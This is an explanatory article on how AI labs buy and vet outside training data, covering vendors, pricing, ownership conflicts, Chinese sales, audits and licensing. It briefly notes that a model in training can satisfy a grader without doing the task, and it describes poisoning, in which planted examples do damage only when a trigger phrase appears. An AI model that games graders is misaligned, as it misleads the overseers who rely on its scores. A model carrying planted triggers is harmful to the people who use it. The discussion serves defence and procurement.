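# Supply-chain trust in training data: how AI labs buy, check and trace data from outside parties

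## What labs buy, from whom, and what they must take on trust

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquires its abilities in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a developer trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The model can then continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In the second, fine-tuning, the developer trains the same model further on a much smaller set of examples, comparisons and graded tasks that show it how to behave. The companies that train the most capable models, usually called labs, make some of this material themselves and buy much of the rest, which they rarely see being made. Supply-chain trust in training data is about what reasons a lab has to rely on material from people it did not hire and cannot observe.

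### The four main products

The simplest product is the written demonstration, which consists of a prompt and a good answer written by a person. Palazzolo gives a real example in *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* OpenAI asked scores of biology PhDs to summarise the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring, in parallel, the effects of many different variants on gene expression. The question and one expert's answer would make a demonstration. Training on it, which engineers call supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability that the model gives to each word of the expert's answer, given the question and the preceding words. This training treats correct and mistaken parts of the answer the same way, so the model learns to imitate both.

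A preference comparison requires less work from the contributor, the person who writes or rates the examples. The contributor sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. For example, a model asked to help a tenant report a broken boiler might produce a short, polite letter and a long lecture on housing law, and the contributor picks the letter. Labs typically use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which can score any answer. In the standard formulation, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, which is about 73% for a one-point gap and about 88% for a two-point gap. The lab then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly, so contributors can influence it without writing any of the text it is trained on.

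A rubric is a checklist with points attached, used to grade work that has no single right answer. A rubric for a lease summary might give two points for the correct end date and two for saying who pays for repairs, and subtract three for any clause the summary mentions that is not in the lease. Another language model usually applies the rubric to each new answer, so a rubric that a lawyer writes in an afternoon can be used to score thousands of answers.

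The most elaborate product is the reinforcement learning (RL) environment, a simulated workspace in which a model practises. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel. In one task, the model must build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and a program called a grader scores the attempt by comparing the result with a reference solution. The model tries many times, and training makes the actions in its successful attempts more likely. A single simulated application can hold hundreds of tasks, but coding environments more often hold one each because setting up a code repository in a given state is easy. Vendors often ship an environment as a container, a package of software with everything it needs to run, so the lab is buying programs to execute as well as text to read.

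These products overlap. A lab can use successful attempts from an environment as demonstrations, or hold an environment back as a test. Reinforcement learning is still the main use of environments. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for it outnumber requests for testing by perhaps ten or twenty to one. But sellers do not always know how customers use their environments. When asked how much customers used them to generate example solutions, one founder found the question pretty hard to answer.

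### Where the data comes from

Most public information is about vendors, which are companies that labs pay to produce or collect data, usually through contractors. According to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025), firms such as Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing pitch themselves as a kind of Uber for AI-training talent. They recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors, and pay some of them hundreds of dollars an hour.

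More figures are public about Mercor, which three school friends founded in 2023, than about any other vendor. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), its chief executive, Foody, put its network at more than five million experts. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays about 30,000 contractors on any given day, for a total of more than $4 million. That is well under 1% of the network, so the five million figure better describes Mercor's reach as a recruiter than the size of its workforce.

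Many start-ups build only RL environments, but the large, older vendors now sell environments too. In 2026 Mercor bought one of these start-ups, Deeptune, whose team, according to Foody, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications.

A lab can also pay a licensor, such as a publisher with an archive or a company with a private codebase, for permission to train on material it holds rights to. Some labs have looked for a way around such deals. According to Foody, as reported in *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* (Zeff, 2025), they hire former senior employees of banks, consultancies and law firms and pay for what they know about the industry. Makers of business software can also help, since they know their own products best. Barber and Denain think it likely that companies in partnerships with labs, such as Benchling with Anthropic and Shopify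 and Stripe with OpenAI, often help to build environments or tasks, though they do not know the terms.

Two other sources involve no vendor. The first is a product's users, who can contribute data knowingly or not. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and trains its own models, can turn records of its users' work into training tasks. The second is public datasets, which anyone can download. Prime Intellect, which runs a public hub for RL environments, offers bounties to people who build them. Public data is cheap and open to inspection, but the lab usually has no contract with the people who made the data, so it can't hold them to any promise about it.

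### From a contractor's desk to the lab

Vendors also buy from one another. According to Briefly's *Who's making the most money in AI?*, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. Scale was then one of the few well-known data vendors, and Mercor was essentially a staffing agency that used language models to read résumés and conduct interviews. A lab that ordered coding data from Scale could therefore have received work by people another company had found and screened.

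Suppose one such engineer writes a bug-fixing task, which consists of a code repository with a fault, an instruction to repair it, a test that fails until someone does so, and a reference solution. The engineer knows where each part came from, but nobody further along the chain has direct knowledge of this. The code may be original or may come from a former employer's private files. The engineer may have written the reference solution, or a chatbot may have produced it in ten seconds.

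The staffing firm, here the subcontractor, has the engineer's name, résumé, interview and invoiced hours. It may also have a log of the engineer's computer activity. Contractors have told reporters that Mercor requires them to install software that tracks what they do on their computers. But a firm that supplies people has no particular reason to study the tasks they write, and it tends not to pass on the interview or the activity log when it hands over the work.

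A task reaches the vendor with perhaps a worker number attached. A reviewer rewrites the instruction, a second contractor tightens the test, and a manager discards a fifth of the batch. Each step may improve the product, but the task now has several authors, and if a line later turns out to be wrong, only the vendor could say who wrote it.

The lab receives a container with this task and perhaps a thousand others. It can run the code, read the instruction and try the test, but it cannot see who wrote the task, where the code came from, the earlier drafts and edits, or the work the vendor discarded, unless its contract requires a provenance record. Such a record states who made an example, when, on what terms and how it was later changed. Contractors also have limited information about the customer. They have described projects with codenames and managers who refer to the customer only as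 "the client". An engineer who notices something odd in a batch has no direct way to warn the people who will train on it.

### How large the market is and what things cost

The Information, a technology news site that saw Mercor's financial documents, reported that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products run on. Mercor told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were top customers.

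Gross revenue is everything that customers pay, and most of it goes to contractors. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds and gives annualised revenue of $2 billion for June. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that the annualised figure had reached $3 billion by the end of October. An annualised figure projects recent sales over a full year, so for a company growing this fast it far exceeds what customers have actually paid. Two-thirds of $2 billion a year is about $3.7 million a day, close to the $4 million or more that Mercor was paying contractors by August. Nearly all of these figures originate with Mercor, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other.

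The interviews by Barber and Denain are the fullest public source on prices. Several interviewees said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. Especially complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but rarely do. Simulated workspaces cost more when they copy the original more faithfully. Barber and Denain cite a figure of around $20,000 from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis for a plain replica of a website, while one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a convincing copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter.

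Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a lab pays roughly four to five times as much to be the only customer for an environment or task. That premium gives some idea of how much a seller expects to earn by selling the same product to several labs.

These are recollections from buyers and sellers with a commercial interest in the market. Deals vary widely, and Barber and Denain expected the picture to look quite different within a year. Independent reporting supports the general scale. In *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*, The Information put the smaller contracts at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. There is no reliable public figure for the total market. The closest is from an earlier report, cited by Barber and Denain, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the year from September 2025. That report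 covers only discussions, and even $1 billion is small beside the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026.

Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, more than the usual price of the task itself. A lab that saves $500 by accepting a worse task can therefore lose several times as much by training on it.

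### Why labs buy, and why some build their own

Large vendors mainly offer people at short notice. They can staff a project faster than a lab could recruit for it, an appeal one founder summed up to Barber and Denain as "they have the guys". Customers also pay for supervision and quality control, which several interviewees thought was harder than finding experts. One researcher described getting hundreds of experts to produce careful work, and catching those who don't, as the grunt work.

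But a lab that does the work in-house avoids paying an intermediary's margin. Mercor kept about 27% of its revenue after direct costs in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子, and expects 46% in 2027. At the 2026 rate, Mercor would keep about $500 of the $1,500 a lab pays for a task. Barber and Denain list two more reasons to work in-house: the lab can keep its training priorities private, and in some fields, especially AI research, its own staff are the experts. One founder had recently seen "substantially more in-housing". Working in-house shortens the supply chain, but a lab that uses its own contractors still can't be sure whether a chatbot wrote their answers.

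Labs also organise their buying differently. The Information found that at some labs, teams or even individual researchers make their own deals with start-ups, and researchers said that Anthropic had tried many different suppliers. OpenAI manages its vendors through a central data team. Letting researchers make their own deals means they can try a new supplier within days, but it also makes it harder for the lab to compile a full list of whose data has gone into a model.

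### What the lab has to trust

Whatever the arrangement, a lab that trains on outside data relies on four things that it cannot fully check for itself.

A lab that buys data trusts that training on it will move the model towards the behaviour the lab wants. A careful reader can catch some failures, such as a wrong date in a lease summary, but others appear only in training, as when a model finds a way to satisfy a grader without doing the task. A lab also often buys expert work because it lacks experts of its own, which makes the work hard for it to check.

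The lab trusts that nobody has tampered with the data. Poisoning means deliberately planting examples to change how the trained model behaves. Careless mistakes vary and tend to look like mistakes, but a saboteur can write examples that are each correct and well made, and that do damage only in combination or only when a particular phrase appears. High marks for quality are therefore weak evidence that the data hasn't been poisoned.

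The lab also trusts that it can legally use the data it has bought. A vendor can pass on only the rights its contributors held, and a paragraph written from general knowledge looks much like one copied from an employer's files. According to Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg, Foody acknowledged at a conference in 2025 that trade secrets could be compromised, given the volume of work that contractors submit.

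Finally, the lab trusts vendors with its plans, and the same vendors often work for its competitors. A vendor that receives an order for five thousand tasks in hospital billing can infer what the lab thinks its model does badly and what it may be about to sell. The instructions and graders also reveal something about how the lab trains its models.

This last concern helps explain why labs disclose so little about their procurement. Barber and Denain describe the trade in environments as largely conducted in private, and their sources spoke anonymously. The revenue figures come from a vendor's documents and its pitch to investors, and what outsiders know about how Anthropic and OpenAI organise their buying comes from researchers who spoke to a journalist. Labs do not routinely publish the names of their suppliers, the share of fine-tuning data they buy, or the terms of purchase. Outsiders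 mostly have to infer whether a given lab asks its vendors for contributors' names, edit histories or screening results.

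## Vetting a vendor: security, ownership and other customers

Before placing an order, a lab can check who owns the vendor, who else buys from it, which subcontractors do the work, how it keeps clients' data apart and whether it is likely to stay in business. It can then buy a small batch and inspect it. Companies have long done this kind of due diligence when they buy software or outsource their payroll. The checks below follow that general practice, because labs publish too little to show which checks they carry out.

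### What labs say about choosing suppliers

Labs describe their training data mainly in system cards, the documents they release with new models. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 lists data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its views on fair pay and safe working conditions. OpenAI's 2025 cards mention data from third-party partners and human trainers. Neither company's cards name a vendor or describe any test of a vendor's ownership, security or other customers.

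Some large companies also publish codes of conduct for suppliers. Google's covers labour conditions, health and safety, the environment and business ethics. It applies equally to server rack makers and data vendors, so it is little help in judging training data.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include several labs, published more specific guidelines in 2022. It asks buyers to pay contributors at least a local living wage, run a pilot before the full project, choose people suited to the task, test the instructions and give contributors a way to ask questions. DeepMind tried the guidelines on its own research projects and worked with the Partnership to publish the results.

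These criteria mostly cover how vendors treat workers. Treatment affects quality because workers on low piece rates have a reason to hurry, but a vendor could meet all the criteria even if half its shares belonged to a competitor of the lab. Labs have not disclosed whether they set a limit on such ownership, ask vendors for client lists or reject vendors with Chinese customers.

### Who owns the vendor

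A large shareholder can often see a company's accounts, and a board member can learn more details, such as which customers are increasing their orders and for what. A lab therefore needs the names of the vendor's main shareholders, directors and lenders, and a list of the information each can demand. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, applies the same reasoning to countries and warns that foreign investors in American data companies might get access to valuable data and intellectual property.

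The best-known ownership case is Scale AI, which sold to many of the leading labs until mid-2025. In June of that year Meta, which competes with several of those customers, paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. Meta's shares carried no votes, so it had little formal control. But Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who knew what Scale's customers had been ordering, left to lead Meta's new AI lab and kept a seat on Scale's board.

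Within days, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's revenue, and had expected to spend about $200 million in 2025. Reuters' sources said that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. Buteau concludes in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* that "neutrality is now part of the product". OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale but said it had started before Meta's announcement, so its departure fits this account less well.

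Scale replied that it remained independent and that its commitment to protecting customers' data had not changed. In July 2025 it laid off about 200 employees, 14% of its staff, and stopped working with about 500 contractors. Jason Droege, then interim chief executive, told staff that Scale had expanded its generative AI business too quickly. The loss of customers may well have contributed to the cuts.

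No public evidence shows that Meta saw another customer's data. But Scale's customers had no way to check, and those with other vendors to choose from could easily leave. TechCrunch reported in August 2025 that, even after Meta took its stake in Scale, researchers in Meta's new lab were also using Surge and Mercor, and that some preferred them.

A similar situation may be developing in China. According to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), Alibaba was said to be leading an investment of about $300 million in UniPat, a data company less than a year old, at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Tencent and the venture capital firm Sequoia China were reportedly taking part. Alibaba and Tencent both train their own models, so any other Chinese lab that buys from UniPat would have to ask what Google asked about Scale.

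### Who else the vendor serves

Most large vendors work for competing labs, so a lab that insisted on an exclusive vendor would have few to choose from. The lab needs to find out what passes from one customer's work into another's. A vendor that sells the same ready-made environment to five labs cheats nobody if all of them know it. But if it adapts a grader that one lab paid it to design and gives it to a rival, it may be cheating the first lab. Contributors also carry knowledge between projects. A doctor who has spent a month applying one lab's rubric will remember it when a second lab's project begins.

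Much of the public argument about vendors' other customers has been about China. In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, two entrepreneurs gave Forbes this figure and said it came from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all data labelling, and Forbes gave no separate amount for RL environments.

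That makes $500 million a second-hand estimate, and other figures don't match it well. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), a Chinese account of the industry, puts China's budget for the most advanced training data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million. The two figures may cover different things, since Forbes's includes simpler labelling work. Quoting the $500 million as spending on expert data or environments therefore claims more than Forbes reported.

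The evidence that sales take place is stronger than the evidence about their size. According to 观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), the New York Post named Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors with Chinese customers. In November ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, added Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint and Invisible. EconoTimes notes that ChinaTalk's evidence varied from company to company and did not establish that all nine had sold environments. ChinaTalk also warned about selling environments for cybersecurity or biology, but did not establish that any of the reported sales were in those fields.

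Mercor's case is the most detailed. ChinaTalk reviewed data indicating that Mercor had sold software-engineering environments to Alibaba. Forbes had earlier described messages that suggested a purchase arrangement between Mercor and an Alibaba employee, but did not identify what was bought. In September 2026, Mercor published a guide to training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on 1,928 tasks written by specialists. The model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16.11% to 27.29%. Anyone can download that model, so the guide does not show that Alibaba paid for the work.

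The guide does suggest how much a fairly small purchase could achieve. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, 1,928 tasks would cost about $400,000 to $3.9 million. Vendors have a strong incentive to publish their better results, and a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to other work. Even so, a vendor that earns little from Chinese customers could still sell them enough data to make a difference to the models they train.

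In December 2026, founders of Micro1 and Scale AI publicly criticised Mercor for selling to Chinese clients, according to Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, which cites a Forbes article. Mercor's chief executive, Foody, confirmed that the company had Chinese clients but said they brought in less than 1% of its revenue. He denied that Mercor had helped anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

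Forbes had earlier put the Chinese share at about 2% of Mercor's revenue in the second quarter. Based on Mercor's sales at the time, that was at least $6 million, or about $25 million a year. By the end of October, on Sacra's $3 billion estimate, 1% would have been $30 million a year, so the share could have halved without sales to China falling. Either amount is about a twentieth of Forbes's $500 million total, so unless that total is too high, other vendors must account for nearly all of it.

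The Chinese share may also grow. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people with knowledge of Mercor's plan to open an office in Asia in 2027 and win more customers there, including Chinese model developers. For an American lab choosing a vendor now, the customers the vendor expects to have in a year may matter more than its current ones.

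### Whether governments should restrict these sales

American politicians took up the issue soon after the Forbes article. In *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, King (2026) quoted Representative Michael McCaul, a former chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, as saying that companies wanting US government business should not also help firms that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. According to 观察者网, Surge had held small Army and Air Force contracts, and Mercor reportedly won a government contract in July 2026.

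On 20 November, the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) announced the results of a joint investigation with the House Committee on Homeland Security. The report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) is mainly about American companies' use of Chinese models, but one of its five findings is that American firms are helping to supply the data that trains those models. In the foreword, the chairmen name Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere, as companies that gave them documents and briefings. None of the three is a data vendor, so the finding may rest largely on what others had already published.

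The committees' recommendation was modest. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a statement Scale published on 5 December, Fenkell (2026) describes it as a call for Congress to examine the sales. Fenkell writes that Scale has long refused to sell data to Chinese labs or train models for them, and has turned down revenue as a result. Fenkell also argues that training data reveals the priorities of the labs that commissioned it. That applies equally to sales between American competitors, and Scale's customers had the same worry about Meta.

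*America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) makes the most developed case for a legal restriction. Under a 2024 executive order, the Justice Department already bars or limits the sale of Americans' bulk personal data to China, but the rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, so it does not cover most expert-written tasks. Dagher proposes a new order and a parallel rule for "covered AI development services". The rule would ban direct sales to listed Chinese developers. For every other sale, the vendor would have to establish who owns the customer and what it will train, and would be liable if it ignored obvious signs of trouble.

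Dagher argues that controls on data could be enforced even though anyone can copy a file. Vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, so they can reasonably be expected to check them. Whistleblowers could also earn 10% to 30% of the penalties, and the largest firms have tens of thousands of contractors who could report violations. Dagher concedes that some data would still get through, but points out that the United States restricts chips even though some are smuggled.

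The comparison with chips is weaker than it looks, because a smuggled chip adds only one chip's worth of computing power, while a single leaked copy of an environment can serve every lab in a country. Dagher's description of the trade as a service is more convincing. Labs run experiments, find what a model still can't do and go back to the vendor for more, and it would be hard to keep that exchange going for months through a front company.

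A second objection is that much of this trade is ordinary business. *The $500M Side Door*, a newsletter article by Roko's Basilisk on the Forbes findings, points out that the Chinese labs bought American expertise legally. Forbes also described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. Such a product reveals little about any one customer's plans, and an American lab that chose not to pay for exclusive use knew that others could buy it. Dagher's proposal does not settle how to treat these products. Its rule is aimed at data made to a customer's specification and exempts data open to the general public, but an off-the-shelf environment sold privately to five labs fits neither category.

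It is also unclear how much a ban would slow Chinese labs. Dagher argues that China's own data industry is underdeveloped. He cites Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and found almost no data industry comparable to America's. But by that autumn, investors were reportedly valuing UniPat at $2.5 billion and some of its competitors at nearly $2 billion. These valuations are bets on future sales, and Z Finance describes much of the Chinese supply as poor. A ban now would probably set Chinese labs back somewhat in quality and time, but it would also give their domestic suppliers customers they might otherwise have struggled to win.

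Some of Mercor's critics also stand to gain from the criticism. Micro1 and Scale compete with it for the same customers, and Scale sued Mercor over trade secrets in 2025. Fenkell's statement appeared while Scale's staff were at a defence conference to meet potential customers, and in it he encourages them to prefer vendors that serve only the United States and its allies. Foody has confirmed that Mercor has Chinese clients, which supports the central allegation, but the competitors' commercial interest is a reason to discount their descriptions of what those clients received. Scale's account of its own sales also needs checking, because no outside body has published an audit of them.

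On this evidence, the case for restricting long-running custom work is reasonable, but the case for banning standard products is much weaker. In either case, American labs can ask each vendor for a list of customers and write limits on reuse into the contract without waiting for Congress.

### Which subcontractors do the work

A vendor's answers are of limited use if another company writes most of the tasks. Z Finance describes orders in China worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) passing through many layers of subcontractors, with the people at the end receiving 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, less than half a dollar. The same article mentions experts who lend their names to data they did not write.

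These reports cover China, and nobody has published a comparable survey of American vendors. Scale's request to Mercor for engineers shows that American vendors have subcontracted too. A lab can ask for each subcontractor's name, country and expected share of the order, and require notice before any of these change.

It also helps to ask how much of the price reaches the person who writes the task. A lab might pay Mercor $1,500 for a task, of which about $1,000 would go to contractors. If another vendor charges the same and its contributors report earning $60 per task, the remaining $1,440 might pay for careful review and software, or for three intermediaries.

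### How the vendor stores and separates clients' data

Much of what a lab sends to a vendor is sensitive, including instructions, rubrics, examples of its model's failures and sometimes access to an unreleased model. A vendor that separates its clients' work well keeps each client's files in a separate workspace, lets contractors open only the projects they are working on, and logs who opened what. It also keeps whoever designs one lab's graders from moving directly to a competitor's equivalent project.

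A vendor can expose customers' confidential information through ordinary document-sharing settings, without a hacker or a disloyal shareholder being involved. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale had kept documents about projects for Meta, Google and xAI, some of them marked confidential, in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly. A customer could have found the problem by asking to see how contractors received their instructions.

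Buyers usually begin with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. The American accountants' professional body defines the SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines a company's controls. The report always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether its systems process information completely and accurately. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. For example, the auditor might sample 25 employees who left during that time and check how quickly the company closed each account.

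ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. To meet it, a company must identify its risks, choose controls to reduce them, review its own performance and fix the problems it finds. The current edition lists 93 controls for reference, and the company must justify leaving any out. An outside certifier audits the company's security management and issues a certificate that is normally valid for three years, with a check every year.

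Both documents are worth having, but a buyer should read the scope first. A certificate may cover the vendor's main office and online platform but not the personal laptops its contractors work on. A SOC 2 report can leave out a subcontractor's controls if it discloses the omission. The report lists failed tests as well as passed ones, and a lab that asks only whether the vendor "has SOC 2" will miss the failures.

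Neither document shows that the data is sound. For the lease summary in the previous section, an auditor can establish that only authorised people could edit it and that the system saved every change, but does not check the end date against the lease. A test of processing integrity might catch a program that dropped every tenth task, but it would miss a wrong answer typed by a contractor, because the system would save that answer exactly as entered. It would also miss poisoned examples planted by a contractor, who is an authorised user doing what the controls allow.

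### Whether the vendor will survive

If a vendor closes halfway through an order, the delivery will be late and the vendor's records of who wrote and changed each task can disappear.

The market is concentrated on both sides. Dagher cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of it. Vendors also depend on very few buyers, as Mercor does on the makers of foundation models, so one buyer's decision can remove a large part of a vendor's income. Examples are Google's reported plan to leave Scale and Meta's pause in its work with Mercor, which followed a breach in March 2026 and was still in force in July. According to 茄子, Mercor expects foundation model makers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, but that is a forecast from a company seeking investment.

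Vendors also sometimes end a contract early. Sama, a data-labelling company with a large workforce in Nairobi, ended its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months earlier than agreed, Time magazine reported the following year. The work had included labelling text about violence and sexual abuse. Sama later closed, which shows that even an established vendor with well-known customers may not be there to answer questions about old data.

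Before ordering, a lab can ask a vendor for audited accounts, the share of revenue that comes from its largest customer, and the number of months it could operate on its current cash. Headline revenue growth is less informative; Z Finance reports that some Chinese data companies have counted betting turnover as revenue. If the vendor's finances look fragile, the lab can still buy, but it should take delivery in small instalments, each with records of who wrote what, and keep a second vendor working on similar tasks. Using a second vendor adds management costs and gives another company insight into the lab's plans.

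### The paid pilot

The lab also orders a pilot batch of perhaps 50 to 200 tasks, because none of these checks involves looking at the data. It pays the normal price so that the vendor treats the batch as real work. The lab's own experts read the tasks, and its engineers run the graders and try to get passing scores without doing the tasks.

The lab can also test the batch by training on it. In an ablation, engineers train two copies of a model in the same way, except that only one receives the vendor's data, and then compare them on tasks that neither has seen. Z Finance and 硅星人Pro both report that Chinese labs now run such tests and blacklist vendors whose data fails. An ablation is the most direct measure of whether data is useful, but it is less reliable for a pilot, because a hundred tasks may change a large model too little to distinguish the effect from ordinary variation between training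 runs.

The larger problem is that vendors can recognize a pilot. Z Finance describes deliveries in which the first 5% of the data was carefully made and the other 95% was padding. On an order of 2,000 tasks, the first 5% is 100 tasks, the size of a typical pilot. If 96% of those 100 tasks were good but only 60% of the remaining tasks were, the pilot would look excellent, but only about 62% of the whole order would be good.

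A lab can make this harder by choosing who does the pilot. It can ask for the full list of people assigned to the main order, pick the pilot's contributors from that list at random, and require later deliveries to use the same worker ID numbers. If most of the pilot's contributors have left by the second month, the pilot provides little evidence about the quality of the current work.

### Two vendors compared

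Suppose a lab wants 2,000 hospital-billing tasks for a product it has not announced. Two fictional vendors, Alder and Birch, have each completed a pilot of 100 tasks.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | A competing lab holds 20% and a board seat | Founders and two investment funds |
| Other customers | Four labs, including its part-owner | Two labs, neither working on healthcare |
| Who writes the tasks | Subcontractors, for 80% of the order | Its own contractors |
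| Security | SOC 2 Type 2, excluding subcontractors | No certificate, but will work on the lab's servers |
| Finances | Profitable | 70% of revenue from one customer, five months' cash |
| Pilot | 96 of 100 tasks good, all by Alder's own staff | 88 of 100 good, by people assigned to the order |
| Price per task | $900 | $1,200 |

Alder looks like the easy choice because it is cheaper, more secure on paper and better in the pilot. A good task costs about $940 from Alder and $1,360 from Birch, counting only the purchase price.

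But the lab will also spend money on training. If it trains on every task it receives, and each task uses $2,400 of computing, as Mechanize estimates, the full cost of a good task is about $3,440 from Alder and $4,090 from Birch. Alder's cost advantage falls from 31% to 16%, and that figure relies on a pilot in which its subcontractors took no part. If 96% of the tasks from Alder's own staff are still good, at least 77% of the subcontractors' tasks must be good for Alder to remain cheaper. The lab has no evidence of the subcontractors' quality, but it could get some by paying for a second pilot that they write.

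A second pilot would not reduce the risk from Alder's owner. A director from a competing lab might hear of the order at Alder's next board meeting and guess at the unannounced product. Alder could promise to keep the order from that director, but the buying lab could not confirm that it had done so.

Birch's weaknesses are easier to work around. The missing certificate matters less if the files never leave the lab's servers, though the lab would still have to check how Birch's contractors log in. To guard against Birch running out of money, the lab could order 250 tasks at a time and collect the contributors' records with each delivery. Birch is the better choice here, though each good task would cost about $650 more if both pilots prove accurate. If the lab had already announced the product, Alder's part-owner would learn much less from the order, and the second pilot would be worth paying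 for.

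## Securing the right to use the data

Suppose the lab orders its 2,000 hospital-billing tasks from Birch. One task in the first delivery contains an insurer's letter refusing to pay for a knee operation, and the model has to draft an appeal. The contractor who wrote the task used to work in a hospital's billing office. The letter is realistic and the grader works, so the task would pass any quality test. But the lab's right to train on it depends on where the contractor got the letter.

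### What the lab has to establish

If the contractor made the letter up, the contractor initially owns the copyright and has to transfer or license it to Birch before Birch can pass it on. If the letter is real, the insurer almost certainly owns the copyright, because under American law an employer owns what its staff write as part of their jobs. The hospital only received a copy, and the contractor took one home.

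A real letter also describes a patient. American hospitals can disclose patient records without the patient's consent only for limited purposes, and European law requires a legal basis, such as consent, for using information about any identifiable person. A patient's consent to an operation and its billing does not cover using the letter to train a model.

The hospital may also object, because its notes on which appeals each insurer tends to accept could be a trade secret. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The contractor can use general skills gained in the old job but can't hand over the notes. A buyer can also be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone obtained the secret improperly, and a lab that asks former billing clerks for real documents will find it hard to claim it didn't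 know.

A seller can hold material lawfully and still have no right to resell it. A publisher's 1995 contract with an author may cover little beyond print, and a company's customers may have sent it documents in confidence. The lab has to trace the rights back through each sale to their original holder.

### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

American courts have not settled whether developers need copyright holders' permission to train on their work. In June 2025 a federal judge, William Alsup, held that training on copyrighted books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Two days later another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances.

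But Alsup also found that the defendant, Anthropic, had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. AP (2026) reported that the payment was about $3,000 a book and that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the 482,000 books covered. According to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November and would cover about 70% of each book's award. The rest would follow Anthropic's last payment into the fund.

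A trial could have cost far more. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, that comes to between about $360 million and $72 billion.

The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, but not the models. It covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. The principle that a lawful use does not excuse an unlawful acquisition applies equally to purchased data, although the books mostly concerned pretraining. A lab that buys files from a vendor knows less about how they were acquired than Anthropic knew about its own downloads.

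### The contract, clause by clause

A contract between the lab and Birch can set what the lab may do with the data, what Birch promises and who pays if a promise turns out to be false, but it cannot change who owns the insurer's letter. The clauses below are common commercial practice, not the terms of any particular lab.

The scope clause sets out the permitted uses. Permission to train does not automatically cover testing, publishing samples or generating new tasks from the old ones. Training also falls outside a permission for retrieval, in which an AI product fetches a passage when a user asks a question. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that made selected books available for AI research products to retrieve. If a lab has already trained outside the agreed scope, it can ask the licensor to extend the permission to cover that past use,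 but by then the lab has little power to negotiate the price.

Labs pay several times the usual price for exclusivity, which bars the vendor from selling the same material to others. If the vendor breaks this promise, the lab can claim damages and perhaps stop further sales, but it can't remove what a competitor's model has already learned from the material.

In a warranty of origin, Birch promises that its contributors created the material or had the right to supply it. Such a general promise is hard for the lab to rely on, though easy for Birch to sign. A better warranty states that every contributor has signed a transfer of rights, that no task contains an employer's documents, and that Birch has kept the signed forms. Even this version only gives the lab a claim against Birch. The insurer never signed the contract, so it can still sue the lab.

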